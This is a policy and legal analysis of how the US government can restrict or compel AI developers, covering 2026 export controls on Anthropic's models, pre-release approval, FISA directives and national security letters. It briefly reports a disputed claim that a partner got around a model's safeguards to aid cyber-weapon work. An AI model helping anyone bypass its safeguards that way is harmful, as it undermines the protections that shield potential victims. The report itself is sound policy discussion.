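Companies usually challenge an agency's decision under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts overturn decisions that are unreasonable or badly explained. Congress exempted export-control decisions from this review, but a company can still argue that officials violated the Constitution or exceeded the power Congress gave them. In *United States v. Bozarov* (1992), a federal appeals court accepted that both kinds of claim could be brought despite a similar exemption in an earlier export law. A judge would probably not consider whether a weakness in a model was serious enough to justify the controls, which is often what the developer most wants to dispute.

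Disobeying the letter while disputing it would be reckless, because a wilful violation carries up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine, far heavier penalties than those under the Defense Production Act.

### The June 2026 order

Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They are the same underlying model, but Fable had extra safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos went to a limited group of users, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

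Two days later Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, told the White House that users could get around Fable's safeguards. Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, was responding to the administration's request for feedback, according to a person familiar with Amazon's discussions. Senior officials then spent about 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily, according to *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours*, a Politico article by Cai and Haslett (2026).

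Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June. It required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could access either model in any country. HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* reports that the requirement was to last until BIS changed or ended it in another letter. Americans could legally keep using the models, but Anthropic couldn't reliably tell its users' nationalities, so it switched both models off for everyone within hours. Its other models stayed available.

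Lutnick cited a regulation on exports for military intelligence. It covers only certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but he applied it to foreigners from everywhere. Harvard Law Review notes that he didn't say what military-intelligence use the models would serve. He also cited a section of the 2018 Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies identified through a process involving several agencies and public comment. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, later told a House committee that the letter had not gone through an interagency review and didn't need one. A company could argue that Commerce had skipped a required step, though Commerce might reply that in 2018 it had already sought public comment on AI as an emerging technology.

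The two sides disagreed about how serious the weakness was. David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead AI adviser, said that a trusted partner had shown how to get around Fable's safeguards in a way that could make a cyber weapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the method essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The company said the demonstration had turned up a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. It added that the government had given it only verbal evidence.

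More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts sided with Anthropic in an open letter asking Lutnick to lift the restrictions. *Industry and academia call on administration to free Anthropic’s AI model* (Kelley, 2026) describes a similar appeal, which included the argument that defenders needed the model to patch their networks.

On 26 June, Lutnick wrote again to let a list of "trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 without a licence. Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June after a review, according to Miller (2026), in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. S&P Global calls this only a partial reversal. The public had been without Fable for 18 days. A legal technology company had sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that access to a hosted model isn't an export, but the end of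 the controls probably left the court little reason to decide the case.

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, objects that export controls work only where there is a physical chokepoint, such as a crate of chips with serial numbers. This objection is fair for software that people have already downloaded, but less convincing for a hosted model, because the developer's own servers are the chokepoint, and Anthropic shut off access in an evening. Running a model in its own cloud helps a developer enforce its usage policy, but also makes it easier for the government to have the model switched off.

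### Approval before release

The administration already had a gentler way to influence releases. In an executive order of 2 June, Trump called for a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government a new model up to 30 days before release. Developers would also work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" who get it early. The order expressly doesn't authorise mandatory licensing. Trump couldn't have imposed licensing without a statute to authorise it, and Just Security expected courts to block any attempt.

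The framework on its own has no legal force, but after Anthropic's experience a developer had reason to treat a request as more than voluntary, because a refusal might lead to a legally binding export letter. At the July hearing, a congressman asked how the government could make the next company come forward. According to S&P Global, Kessler replied that developers who ignore the order's process have now seen that the bureau has "tools at our disposal" to restrict their models.

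OpenAI complied without receiving a letter. On 26 June it released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government, and said the government had requested the limit. Sam Altman, its chief executive, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. The administration cleared a broad release in early July, according to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

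Officials also began to influence who could use the most capable hacking models. Anthropic had chosen the users of its Mythos cybersecurity model through Project Glasswing, and OpenAI had a similar programme called Daybreak. Constantin (2026) reports in *The White House is now deciding who gets access* that both companies' user lists now need government approval under a programme called Gold Eagle. Her account relies on CNBC, which cited two unnamed people. The White House says participation is voluntary.

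The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but didn't publish it. It was still secret on 13 October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, listed basic unknowns, such as which models it covers and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Such a restriction could matter a great deal to Britain's AI Security Institute, which had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch.

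Because of the secrecy, outsiders also cannot know whether the framework limits what officials may use a model for. Officials who receive a model a month early could test it for dangerous abilities or learn to use those abilities themselves. A published framework could at least forbid testers from passing what they learn to an intelligence service.

The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) describes the order as a "de facto involuntary licensing" system. The left-leaning Center for American Progress agrees, and warns that officials could secretly give political allies early access or hold back a rival company's model. The Center concedes that another administration might have acted similarly against Anthropic's models.

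Requiring approval before release also affects whether developers share safety findings. When the House committee asked Kessler whether BIS had done its own analysis of Fable, he said such assessments were the job of CAISI, the testing centre to which developers voluntarily submit their models. If a developer gave CAISI the hacking write-up "for defensive use only", Commerce could cite it as a reason to restrict the model. Commerce might well be keeping its promise, since stopping foreign hackers is a defensive purpose. But the developer would have supplied the evidence used to restrict its own sales, and other developers might decide to write less down.

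### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using the administration's new name for AI. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes a two-page document that asks developers of the most advanced models for four things:

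- internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended
- an internal team that checks those controls
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- a board committee that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems

All four concern how companies supervise themselves. The reported terms don't give the government access to models or audit results, and they don't limit what it may do with either. Under one provision, companies should ensure that their models don't hack into systems "in unintended ways", which wouldn't cover an intelligence service that uses a model to hack on purpose. Neither a developer defending a purpose limit nor the Pentagon trying to remove one could therefore rely on the Accord.

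The Accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves, but the text says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. The Accord could still have some indirect effect, because the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive customers and might treat a broken public promise as deception. The Commerce Department could also cite a failed audit when explaining why it restricted a model.

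### Security reasons or pressure over use limits

Some people suspected from the start that the June order continued the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. Commerce had restricted only Anthropic's models, and according to Rozenshtein, the government reportedly had no plans to restrict others with comparable hacking abilities. Hegseth celebrated the order as proof that he had been right to throw the company out of the Pentagon. Lawrence (2026), in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, reports that a senior official blamed the order on Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the vulnerabilities, which had damaged the government's trust.

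The security explanation fits the main events better. The warning came from one of Anthropic's investors two days after the launch, and officials asked for a voluntary withdrawal before sending the letter. OpenAI had accepted "all lawful purposes" in its Pentagon contract, yet the government asked it to delay a release in the same month. Most importantly, Commerce lifted the controls while Anthropic kept its bans on mass surveillance and lethal autonomous warfare. If officials wanted those limits removed, they gave up their leverage without getting anything for it.

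The earlier dispute may still have made the response harsher. Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic got an order rather than a request, although it had reportedly turned down a request first. Officials who already considered the company hostile would have been less likely to believe its assurances about a jailbreak.

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's negotiator with Anthropic, now also sits on Trump's "super intelligence" task force. In October, he vowed to use export controls and other executive tools to check AI companies that don't cooperate with the government, according to The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*. In the same interview, he ruled out Anthropic's return to the Pentagon (Stan, 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*).

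"Cooperate" could mean letting officials test a model before release, which would fit what Kessler told Congress. It could also mean accepting the Pentagon's contract terms, and a developer negotiating with Michael would have to consider that possibility. Michael doesn't control export licensing, but his department reviews the applications.

If Commerce restricted a model to punish a developer for publicly defending its limits, the developer could bring the kind of First Amendment claim that Anthropic won before Judge Lin. The exemption from ordinary review wouldn't prevent that, and Michael's remarks might help prove the motive. Delay would be a bigger problem. Anthropic waited 17 days for Lin's first order, which is quick for a federal court. If a developer had sued on the day of the June letter and waited as long, it would have won a similar order only one day before Commerce lifted the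 controls.

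## What can FISA compel an AI company to do?

Under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), the government can make an AI company hand over a foreign target's conversations and files and give the technical help needed to collect them. The Act probably doesn't let the government take the company's own model weights or safety findings, or order a general redesign of its product. These conclusions are inferences from the statute's wording and a few older cases, because the court that applies the Act works in secret and no public ruling deals with an AI developer.

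The Act gives the government two main ways to compel a company's help. Under Title I, which dates from 1978, a judge approves each target. Under Section 702, which Congress added in 2008, a judge approves a surveillance programme for up to a year, and officials then choose the targets and send directives to companies. Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026, but directives issued before then remain in force, reportedly until 17 March 2027.

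### Title I orders

Suppose a weapons broker in Dubai uses an American chatbot to draft contracts and plan shipments that evade sanctions. American investigators suspect that he works for a foreign government. To read his chats under Title I of FISA, they need the Attorney General's approval and then an order from the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, whose judges normally hear only the government's side. The judge must find probable cause to believe that the broker is an agent of a foreign power and that he is using the account or is about to use it.

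According to the U.S. Code's *Issuance of order*, the judge can then direct a carrier, landlord, custodian "or other specified person" to provide the information, facilities or technical assistance that the surveillance requires. An AI developer would almost certainly count as a "person". It must keep the surveillance secret and disrupt its service to the broker as little as possible. The government pays the developer at the going rate, and nobody can sue the developer for helping. An order against a foreign agent like the broker can last up to a year, while one against an American agent can last up to 90 days before the government has to ask for an extension. Another part of FISA allows physical searches on similar terms, and the government can use it to get stored files.

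Title I suits a case like this one, where investigators already know a good deal about the target. It's a poor tool for watching thousands of people, because each application needs sworn facts about a particular target. It also doesn't cover a foreigner who merely knows something useful, such as a scientist who has heard about a weapons programme but doesn't work for any government.

### How a Section 702 directive works

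Section 702 removes both obstacles. The Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence first send the court a certification, a sworn document that sets out how agencies will choose targets, handle what they collect and search it later. The certification doesn't have to identify the accounts or premises involved. A judge has 30 days to decide whether it is complete and whether the procedures satisfy the statute and the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches.

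Once the judge approves, the two officials can send the chatbot's developer a directive. The U.S. Code's *Procedures for targeting certain persons outside the United States* requires the developer to "immediately" provide "all information, facilities, or assistance necessary to accomplish the acquisition". Analysts can then add the broker's account to the collection if they reasonably believe that he is a foreigner outside the United States and expect to get foreign intelligence from it. No judge reviews the targets individually, and the government counted about 292,000 of them in 2024.

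A developer that objects can ask the surveillance court to modify or set aside the directive. The court must assign a judge within 24 hours, and the judge has five days to throw out a frivolous objection. The judge must rule on a serious one within 30 days, though the court can extend these deadlines. The developer can win only by showing that the directive doesn't meet the requirements of Section 702 or is otherwise unlawful. As with other valid orders, a promise to customers doesn't excuse the developer from complying. A usage policy that forbids surveillance doesn't help either, because the government is asking for the broker's chats, not permission to use the model.

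If the developer refuses to comply, the Attorney General can ask for an order compelling it to do so, and a judge can punish disobedience of that order as contempt. Either side can appeal to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court of Review and then to the Supreme Court. The directive stays in effect unless a judge changes it. All filings are under seal, and the government can ask the judge to read its evidence without showing it to the developer.

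### Yahoo's refusal

Yahoo is the best-known company to fight such a directive. In August 2007 Congress passed the Protect America Act, a temporary forerunner of Section 702. That autumn the government served directives on Yahoo, which then ran one of the world's largest email services. Yahoo refused to comply, arguing that collecting its users' messages without a warrant violated the Fourth Amendment.

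The government asked the surveillance court to compel compliance in November 2007. The Protect America Act expired in February 2008, before the court ruled, but the judge decided that he could still enforce directives issued under it because the transition rules kept them in force. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026), which doesn't name Yahoo, treats this ruling as a guide to the legal position after June 2026.

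In April 2008 the judge ordered Yahoo to comply. Yahoo appealed and asked him to suspend the order in the meantime, but he refused. The government then proposed a fine of at least $250,000 a day, doubling every week. At that rate, Yahoo would have owed about $26 million after four weeks and more than $400 million after eight. Yahoo began complying in May.

The Court of Review upheld the directives in August. It let Yahoo argue on behalf of its users, which courts often don't allow, but held that the government didn't need a warrant to collect foreign intelligence from targets reasonably believed to be abroad. The judges thought the surveillance reasonable because the government had adopted safeguards for choosing targets and handling Americans' messages. They accepted the government's assurance that it kept no database of messages picked up incidentally from Americans who weren't targets.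 They also saw no evidence that officials were abusing the power, but Yahoo had little means of finding any.

A redacted opinion published in January 2009 omitted Yahoo's name. The company couldn't tell its users about the case until 2013, and the government released most of the record a year later.

An AI developer making the same argument today would probably do worse, because judges now review the targeting and handling procedures in advance, which they did much less under the 2007 law. Yahoo's experience also suggests that a developer can't expect to keep refusing to comply until an appeal ends, because the fines would grow from an amount a large company could easily pay in the first week to one it couldn't pay by the tenth.

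### Is an AI developer an "electronic communication service provider"?

Another company argued that it couldn't be given a Section 702 directive because it wasn't an "electronic communication service provider". The surveillance court agreed in 2022, and so did the Court of Review in 2023. The company's identity and the details of its service remain secret, but the *New York Times* later reported that the dispute concerned data centres for cloud computing. Only an electronic communication service provider has to obey a Section 702 directive, so an AI developer would look first at how the law defines that term.

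The U.S. Code's *Definitions* covers six groups. The first, telephone companies and other telecommunications carriers, is not relevant here. The second is anyone who provides an electronic communication service, meaning one that lets users send or receive messages. A chatbot's users send messages, but the messages go to the company's own machine. In 2005 a federal judge in New York held that the airline JetBlue didn't provide a communication service merely because customers used its website to book flights. A developer could make the same argument about its chatbot, but the argument would be weaker if the product also offered group chats or sent emails for its users.

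A developer would find it harder to argue that it is outside the third group, providers of a "remote computing service". The U.S. Code defines this as "the provision to the public of computer storage or processing services" through an electronic communications system. A chatbot company receives text over the internet, processes it on its own computers, returns an answer and usually stores the conversation. Its customers are paying for the processing itself, whereas JetBlue processed data in order to sell seats. A company that rents out computers on which customers run their own models fits the definition at least as well.

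A developer that offers a model only to a few dozen approved organisations could argue that it isn't offering the service "to the public". But the fourth group covers any other communication service provider with access to messages, so the developer would again have to explain why a chatbot isn't a communication service.

In 2024, after the government lost the data-centre case, Congress added the fifth group, which covers any other service provider with "access to equipment that is being or may be used to transmit or store" communications. A developer whose servers hold chats from a few dozen organisations has such access, even if its service isn't open to the public. The owner of the building that houses the servers does too, if it provides some service there. The sixth group covers the officers, employees, custodians and agents of all the others, so a directive could apparently go to an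 individual engineer.

Critics said that the 2024 amendment could turn ordinary businesses into government spies. Senator Ron Wyden, a Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, warned that it could apply to anyone who installs or repairs an office's internet equipment. Marc Zwillinger, who represented Yahoo in the 2008 case, raised similar objections. The Justice Department replied that it would apply the new wording only to the type of company in the secret case. But Congress expressly exempted hotels, homes, community facilities and restaurants, which would have been largely unnecessary if the wording covered only data centres.

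The department's assurance is itself a voluntary limit on government use, and a later Attorney General could abandon it. The assurance doesn't matter much to the large chatbot companies, because they probably qualified as remote computing services before 2024. It matters more to firms on the edge of the industry, such as a contractor that maintains a developer's servers or a start-up that monitors other companies' models for faults.

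A developer that only publishes its weights for others to download is the least exposed to FISA demands, because it neither processes nor stores users' conversations and so has none to hand over. The same is true of a developer whose model runs on a customer's own machines, if the developer has no access to those machines.

Even if a developer falls outside the definition, the government could still use a directive to get its users' chats. Many developers run their models on computers rented from Amazon, Google or Microsoft. The government could send the directive to the cloud company instead, and if that company can read the stored chats, the developer might never find out.

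### What the government could demand

**Conversations and files.** A directive could reach the broker's prompts, the chatbot's answers, the documents he uploads and whatever the product "remembers" about him, because these are all either communications to or from him or files he has stored with the provider. The government could also ask for his future chats. If the developer normally deletes chats after a day, an official could reasonably describe keeping copies of the broker's chats as "assistance necessary to accomplish the acquisition".

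Section 702 forbids the government from intentionally collecting messages that merely mention a target, so the government couldn't use it to make the developer search every customer's chats for the broker's name. Title I has no equally explicit ban. In 2016 Reuters reported that Yahoo had built software to search all its customers' incoming emails for a particular set of characters at the request of American intelligence. The *New York Times* then reported that a surveillance court judge had issued an individual order, and that Yahoo had adapted a filter it already used against spam and child abuse images. Yahoo called the Reuters report misleading. If the accounts are broadly right, they matter for AI developers, because many already run classifiers over their customers' prompts to catch misuse and could add one more pattern with little engineering.

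**Model weights.** A directive demanding the developer's own weights would go beyond assistance with the acquisition, because the weights aren't the broker's communications and the government doesn't need them to read his chats. But if a laboratory in Shenzhen were a lawful target and stored its own model on an American company's cloud, the weights would be among its stored files, and the government would probably argue that it could collect them like any other document.

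**Safety findings.** Section 702 doesn't let an agency target the developer's American staff to get the hacking write-up, or order the developer to produce it as a business record. But suppose the developer emails the write-up to an official at Britain's AI Security Institute, with the condition "for defensive use only", and the official stores it with an American email provider. Because the official is a foreigner outside the United States, the agencies could target the official's account if their certification covered the subject. They could then get the write-up from the email provider without the developer or the British government knowing. Britain is a close intelligence partner, so American officials may well have agreed not to do this, but Section 702 doesn't exempt allies. A developer that shares findings with foreign testers could reduce the risk by encrypting them so that the email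 provider can't read them.

**Changes to the product.** FISA compels "assistance", and its text doesn't clearly limit how much engineering that can involve. Copying the broker's chats to a government server is an easy case. A harder case is a service designed so that the developer's own staff can't read what customers type, as Apple's Private Cloud Compute is for AI requests. To get readable chats from such a service, the government would need the company to change the design.

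In written answers to Wyden in 2017, the government said it didn't need the surveillance court's approval before asking a company for that kind of help under Section 702. It said it would have to go to the court only if the company refused, and that it had not yet done so over encryption. A company could therefore agree to weaken its product without a judge considering whether the law required it to.

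A company that resisted could cite a precedent from ordinary wiretap law. In *The Company v. United States* (2003), the FBI wanted to listen to suspects through a car's built-in emergency call system, which couldn't put through an emergency call while agents listened. A federal appeals court ruled that the company didn't have to help, because the wiretap statute required a "minimum of interference" with the customer's service. FISA uses the same phrase. The precedent would protect a developer whose product stopped working properly under surveillance, but not obviously one whose product still worked but was less private.

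FISA is much less likely to cover an order to retrain a model without its safeguards. Retraining would change which requests the model refuses, and the government doesn't need that change to collect a target's messages. Analysing the messages afterwards also doesn't count as acquiring them, so a directive shouldn't be able to make a developer supply its model to the analysts.

### What agencies may do with the chats

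Once the developer hands over the broker's chats, its privacy policy no longer applies to them. FISA requires agencies to follow minimisation procedures, which limit how they collect, keep and share private information about Americans who haven't consented. The procedures still allow agencies to use what they need for foreign intelligence, and to keep and share evidence of a crime. If the broker pasted in emails from a shipping clerk in Houston, an agency would normally have to leave the clerk's name out of its reports, unless readers needed it to understand the intelligence.

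The broker gets almost none of this protection because he is a foreigner abroad. FISA treats customers in Houston and Dubai very differently, even if an AI company has promised them all the same privacy. American companies count as "United States persons", so the rules would also apply to the developer's information in the intercepted hacking write-up. But the rules wouldn't preserve the condition "for defensive use only", and an agency could keep the method if it had foreign intelligence value.

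Section 702 also restricts searches of what agencies have already collected. The strictest rules apply to the FBI:

- An agent who searches for an American by name must write down the factual reason and get approval from a supervisor or an FBI lawyer, except where there is a threat to life.
- A search for a politician or a news organisation needs the deputy director's approval, unless it is urgent.
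- Agents may not run a search solely to find evidence of a crime, with narrow exceptions.
- Political appointees may not take part in approving the sensitive searches.

FISA's rules bind every agency that receives the data, whether or not the company knows what happened to it, while a company's terms bind at best the agency that signed them. A judge reviews the procedures before the programme starts or continues, and can order the government to fix a defect or stop. Agencies then generally can't use information about Americans collected under the faulty part. By contrast, a developer suing over a broken contract would usually get money at most. Inspectors general can also review compliance, and officials must report on it to the court and Congress every six months.

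A court opinion released in 2023 disclosed that the FBI had improperly searched Section 702 data more than 278,000 times, including for people who had protested after the killing of George Floyd and for donors to a congressional campaign. Congress tightened the rules the following year. In a decision made public in January 2025, a federal judge in Brooklyn held that the FBI generally needed a warrant to search the data for an American resident, but she still let prosecutors use the evidence.

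According to The American Prospect (2026), when the surveillance court renewed the programme on 17 March 2026, the judge objected to tools that agencies had built to help analysts process messages, including filters for finding people who had been in contact with foreign targets. The contents of the court's opinion are still largely unknown. In September, the administration missed the legal deadline for declassifying the opinion (Baratta, 2026, *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion*).

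AI may make this kind of problem more common. The statute defines a query as the use of "one or more terms" to retrieve messages of or concerning Americans. Typing the Houston clerk's name into a database is plainly a query. But if an analyst asks a model to read all the broker's messages and list anyone who seems nervous, the analyst might learn the same thing without typing a name, and the government could argue that the search rules for Americans don't apply. A developer's usage policy that banned using the model to build profiles of Americans would cover both cases, so it can be stricter than the statute, though much harder to enforce.

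### After the 2026 lapse

The repeal of Section 702 took effect automatically on 12 June 2026, without a vote in Congress to abolish it. The 2024 law had set the section to expire in April 2026, and Congress later moved the date to June. On 11 June, the House failed to pass another short extension as members left for a recess, according to Roll Call's *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse* (2026).

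Transition rules keep any existing "order, authorization, or directive" in effect until it expires. The court had approved the latest certifications on 17 March, according to the Brennan Center, a legal institute that wants tighter limits on the programme. It argued before the lapse that surveillance would lawfully continue for the rest of the year, so Congress needn't panic and renew the law unchanged. EPIC, a privacy group, makes the same point in *The FISA Section 702 Debate* (2026). Chuck Grassley, the Republican chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, agreed that safeguards existed but called it dangerous to assume that the programme would run smoothly, News From The States reported.

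Grassley was partly worried about companies. Some commentators expected providers to resist directives, or to fear that they had lost their protection from lawsuits. The Congressional Research Service explains that companies keep this protection for existing directives and can still challenge them, and that the court can still hold companies in contempt. An AI company that ignores a directive it received in May therefore still risks being held in contempt.

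A company that had received no directive by 12 June has a better argument. The transition rules preserve directives already issued, so the company could argue that officials can no longer issue new ones. The government would answer that the March authorisation is still in force, that the old law still applies to it, and that officials carry it out by issuing directives. That answer is plausible, but there is no public ruling on it. The question could matter for a young AI company that had few foreign users when the court approved the programme and has millions now.

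If Congress does nothing, the government will generally need a Title I order for each target once the existing authorisation expires. It could still get the broker's chats, but it would probably have to give up many of its other targets. In June, Grassley and Senator Tom Cotton, who chairs the Intelligence Committee, urged the administration to prepare an executive order to fill the gap if necessary. A president can direct agencies to collect more abroad, but would find it much harder to force an American company to help by executive order, because Congress made FISA and the criminal wiretap laws the exclusive means for most electronic surveillance inside the country.

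Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, and supporters of Section 702 want to renew it before the new Congress meets in January. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, has proposed attaching it to the annual defence bill (Baratta, 2026, *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*). Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, also wants to act quickly because he expects the next Congress to pass "a very different 702". Wyden opposes renewal without major reforms and told The Intercept that he had never felt so close to getting them (Sledge, 2026, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*). As of 5 December, no vote on renewal had been reported in either chamber since the election.

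Which bill passes will directly affect AI companies. One House bill would restore Section 702 unchanged, including the 2024 definition of a provider. A Senate bill, S. 3893, would narrow that definition and require a warrant before officials search the collected data for Americans. The narrower definition might still cover the main chatbot companies, depending on whether it keeps remote computing services.

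## What can national security letters and ordinary court orders demand?

The FBI can use a national security letter to find out who holds an account at an AI company, but not what that person typed. Investigators can get much more through the ordinary courts, using a warrant for the conversations or a grand jury subpoena for a safety finding. A judge in a private lawsuit can also make a company keep chats it promised to delete. Courts have not settled whether a judge can make a company write new software for investigators, because the government dropped its two best-known cases against Apple in 2016 before any appeals court ruled.

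### Records about an account

Suppose agents investigating the weapons broker in Dubai discover that he shares a chatbot account with someone in Ohio, who registered it under a nickname. They can demand that person's name from the developer with a national security letter, which doesn't need a judge's approval. *Counterintelligence access to telephone toll and transactional records*, a section of the U.S. Code, lets the FBI director sign the letter or delegate this only to a deputy assistant director or above at headquarters, or to the special agent in charge of a field office. The signer must certify that the records are relevant to an authorised investigation of international terrorism or foreign spying. An investigation of an American can't be based solely on activity that the First Amendment protects. The letter must identify a specific person, organisation, phone number or account, so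 the FBI can't use one to demand a developer's whole customer list.

That statute covers communication companies. Three others cover credit agencies and financial institutions.

| Statute | Who receives the letter | What the FBI can get |
|---|---|---|
| 18 U.S.C. 2709 | Phone and electronic communication companies | Subscriber details and billing records for calls, and arguably other records of who contacted whom |
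| 15 U.S.C. 1681u | Credit reporting agencies | Names, addresses, employers, and the banks a person uses |
| 15 U.S.C. 1681v | Credit reporting agencies | Full credit reports, in terrorism cases only |
| 12 U.S.C. 3414 | Financial institutions | Financial records |

An AI developer would normally receive only the first kind. But the FBI could also send a letter to the Ohio user's bank, whose card records would show a monthly payment to the developer.

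None of these statutes covers the content of messages, so the FBI needs a warrant or a FISA order to read the chats. They also don't cover model weights or safety findings, because those aren't records about a subscriber.

The hard cases are the records in between, such as login times and internet addresses. One paragraph of the statute mentions "electronic communication transactional records", but the paragraph on what the FBI may request lists only name, address, length of service and telephone billing records. In 2008 the Office of Legal Counsel advised that the FBI could request only the listed items. Some internet companies then stopped handing over anything else, and the FBI asked Congress to add electronic communication transactional records to the list. In June 2016 a Senate amendment to do so fell two votes short of the 60 it needed.

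A chatbot company might also argue that it doesn't have to answer these letters. The statute applies to a "wire or electronic communication service provider" and, unlike Section 702, doesn't mention remote computing services, the category that fits a chatbot best. The argument is reasonable but would probably give the company little protection. Many chatbots now let users message one another, which could bring them under the statute, and prosecutors can get a subscriber's name with a grand jury subpoena, which doesn't need a judge's approval either.

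### Challenging a letter

If a company ignores a letter, the government has to ask a court to enforce it, and the company is in contempt only if it disobeys the court's order. The U.S. Code's *Judicial review of requests for information* also lets the company petition its local federal district court first, and the court may change or cancel the request if compliance would be "unreasonable, oppressive, or otherwise unlawful". As with a FISA directive, the challenge is largely secret, and the company may not see the government's evidence.

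A developer has little reason to pay lawyers to protect one customer's name and address, particularly when it expects to lose. Companies have put most of their effort into fighting the secrecy requirements that come with national security letters.

The FBI issued 8,865 letters in 2025, down from 10,854 the year before, according to ODNI's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026), from the office that coordinates the American intelligence agencies. A letter about three email addresses counts as three requests, and by that measure the total fell from 37,267 to 29,203. The Justice Department breaks the 2025 requests down as follows:

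- 7,519 concerned 1,962 Americans (a category that includes permanent residents).
- 14,004 concerned 3,819 foreigners.
- 7,680 asked only for subscriber details, about 1,690 people whose nationality the FBI often didn't know.

The FBI used these letters on far fewer people than the roughly 350,000 whom the government targeted under Section 702 that year, and its count may include some people more than once. Neither report gives a figure for AI companies.

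### The secrecy order

The FBI can forbid the recipient of a national security letter to reveal that it received one. To do so, an official of the same rank as the signer need only certify that disclosure may endanger national security or someone's safety, or interfere with an investigation or diplomatic relations. The recipient can still tell its lawyers and the employees who need to find the records. Anyone who violates the ban with intent to obstruct an investigation faces up to five years in prison.

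In 2004 the FBI sent a national security letter to Nicholas Merrill, who ran a small internet company in New York, and he sued under the name John Doe. At the time, a recipient who wanted to challenge the ban on disclosing the letter had to sue, and the judge had to accept a senior official's word that disclosure was dangerous unless the official had acted in bad faith. In *Doe v. Mukasey* (2008), a federal appeals court in New York held that both rules violated the First Amendment. It suggested that the FBI tell recipients they could object, and go to court itself if they did.

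Congress adopted that approach in 2015. A company that wants a judge to review the secrecy order need only notify the government, which then has 30 days to ask a court to keep the order in place. But the judge must keep it in place if there is reason to believe that disclosure may cause one of the listed harms.

The FBI dropped its demand for Merrill's records in 2006, but a secrecy order kept him from publishing the full list of what it had wanted until 2015. The list went well beyond a name and a phone bill, and included a customer's web browsing history and online purchases. For eleven years, the order kept the public from seeing how broadly the FBI read the statute.

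The phone company CREDO and the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare also challenged the revised law. In 2017 the Ninth Circuit applied strict scrutiny, the most demanding First Amendment test, which requires the government to show that a restriction is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. The court upheld the law, relying on the individual certification and the recipient's right to a court hearing. The companies objected that an order could last indefinitely. FBI rules call for a review three years after an investigation begins and another when it closes, so an order in a case that never closes might get no further review. The judges answered that a court can require the government to justify the secrecy again later. But somebody has to ask the court to do so, and a company may have forgotten about a request it answered years earlier.

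### What companies may publish

Companies can't publish the exact number of secret national security demands they receive, but the U.S. Code's *Public Reporting by Persons Subject to Orders* lets them publish ranges. A company can report national security letters and FISA demands separately every six months, in ranges of 1,000 or 500. Or it can report a combined total, in ranges of 250 every six months or 100 every year. The lowest range always starts at zero.

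Twitter sued in 2014 for the right to publish the exact number of national security requests it received in the second half of 2013. In *Twitter v. Garland* (2023), the Ninth Circuit ruled for the government. After reading classified evidence, the judges accepted that exact figures could help foreign adversaries work out which services American agencies were watching. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in January 2024.

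OpenAI reports national security demands in the combined half-yearly band. Its *Report on Government Requests for User Data* for July to December 2025 lists 0–249 demands, affecting 0–249 accounts. OpenAI can give exact figures for ordinary requests. In the same months it received 224 requests for account details and disclosed data in 146 of those cases. It also received 75 requests for content, such as prompts and files, and disclosed data in 62. Its *Trust & transparency* page shows that requests rose in the first half of 2026, to 620 for account details and 146 for content. In the second half of 2024, OpenAI had counted 57 and 13.

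Anthropic receives far fewer requests. Its *Government Requests Report* for July to December 2025 lists 20 requests for account details, 7 of which produced data, and 2 for content, both of which did. It received neither kind in the first half of that year. Anthropic chose to report national security demands in the narrowest band, which comes with a one-year delay, so its latest figure is 0–99 for all of 2024. Google also reports in bands, but it combines the figures for its services, so outsiders can't tell how many demands concern its Gemini chatbot rather than Gmail.

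A company that has never received a secret demand may say so. It might still prefer to report a range such as "0–249", because switching from "none" to a range from one year to the next would reveal that it had received its first demand. OpenAI's and Anthropic's figures are therefore consistent with their having received no secret demands.

If a company that reports letters and FISA demands separately gets its first FISA order for a new service, the statute also requires it to leave that order out of its reports for 540 days. This delay could matter for AI companies because they launch products often, though the government might treat a new model as an update to an existing service, which the rule exempts.

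### Conditions that a partner can't defend

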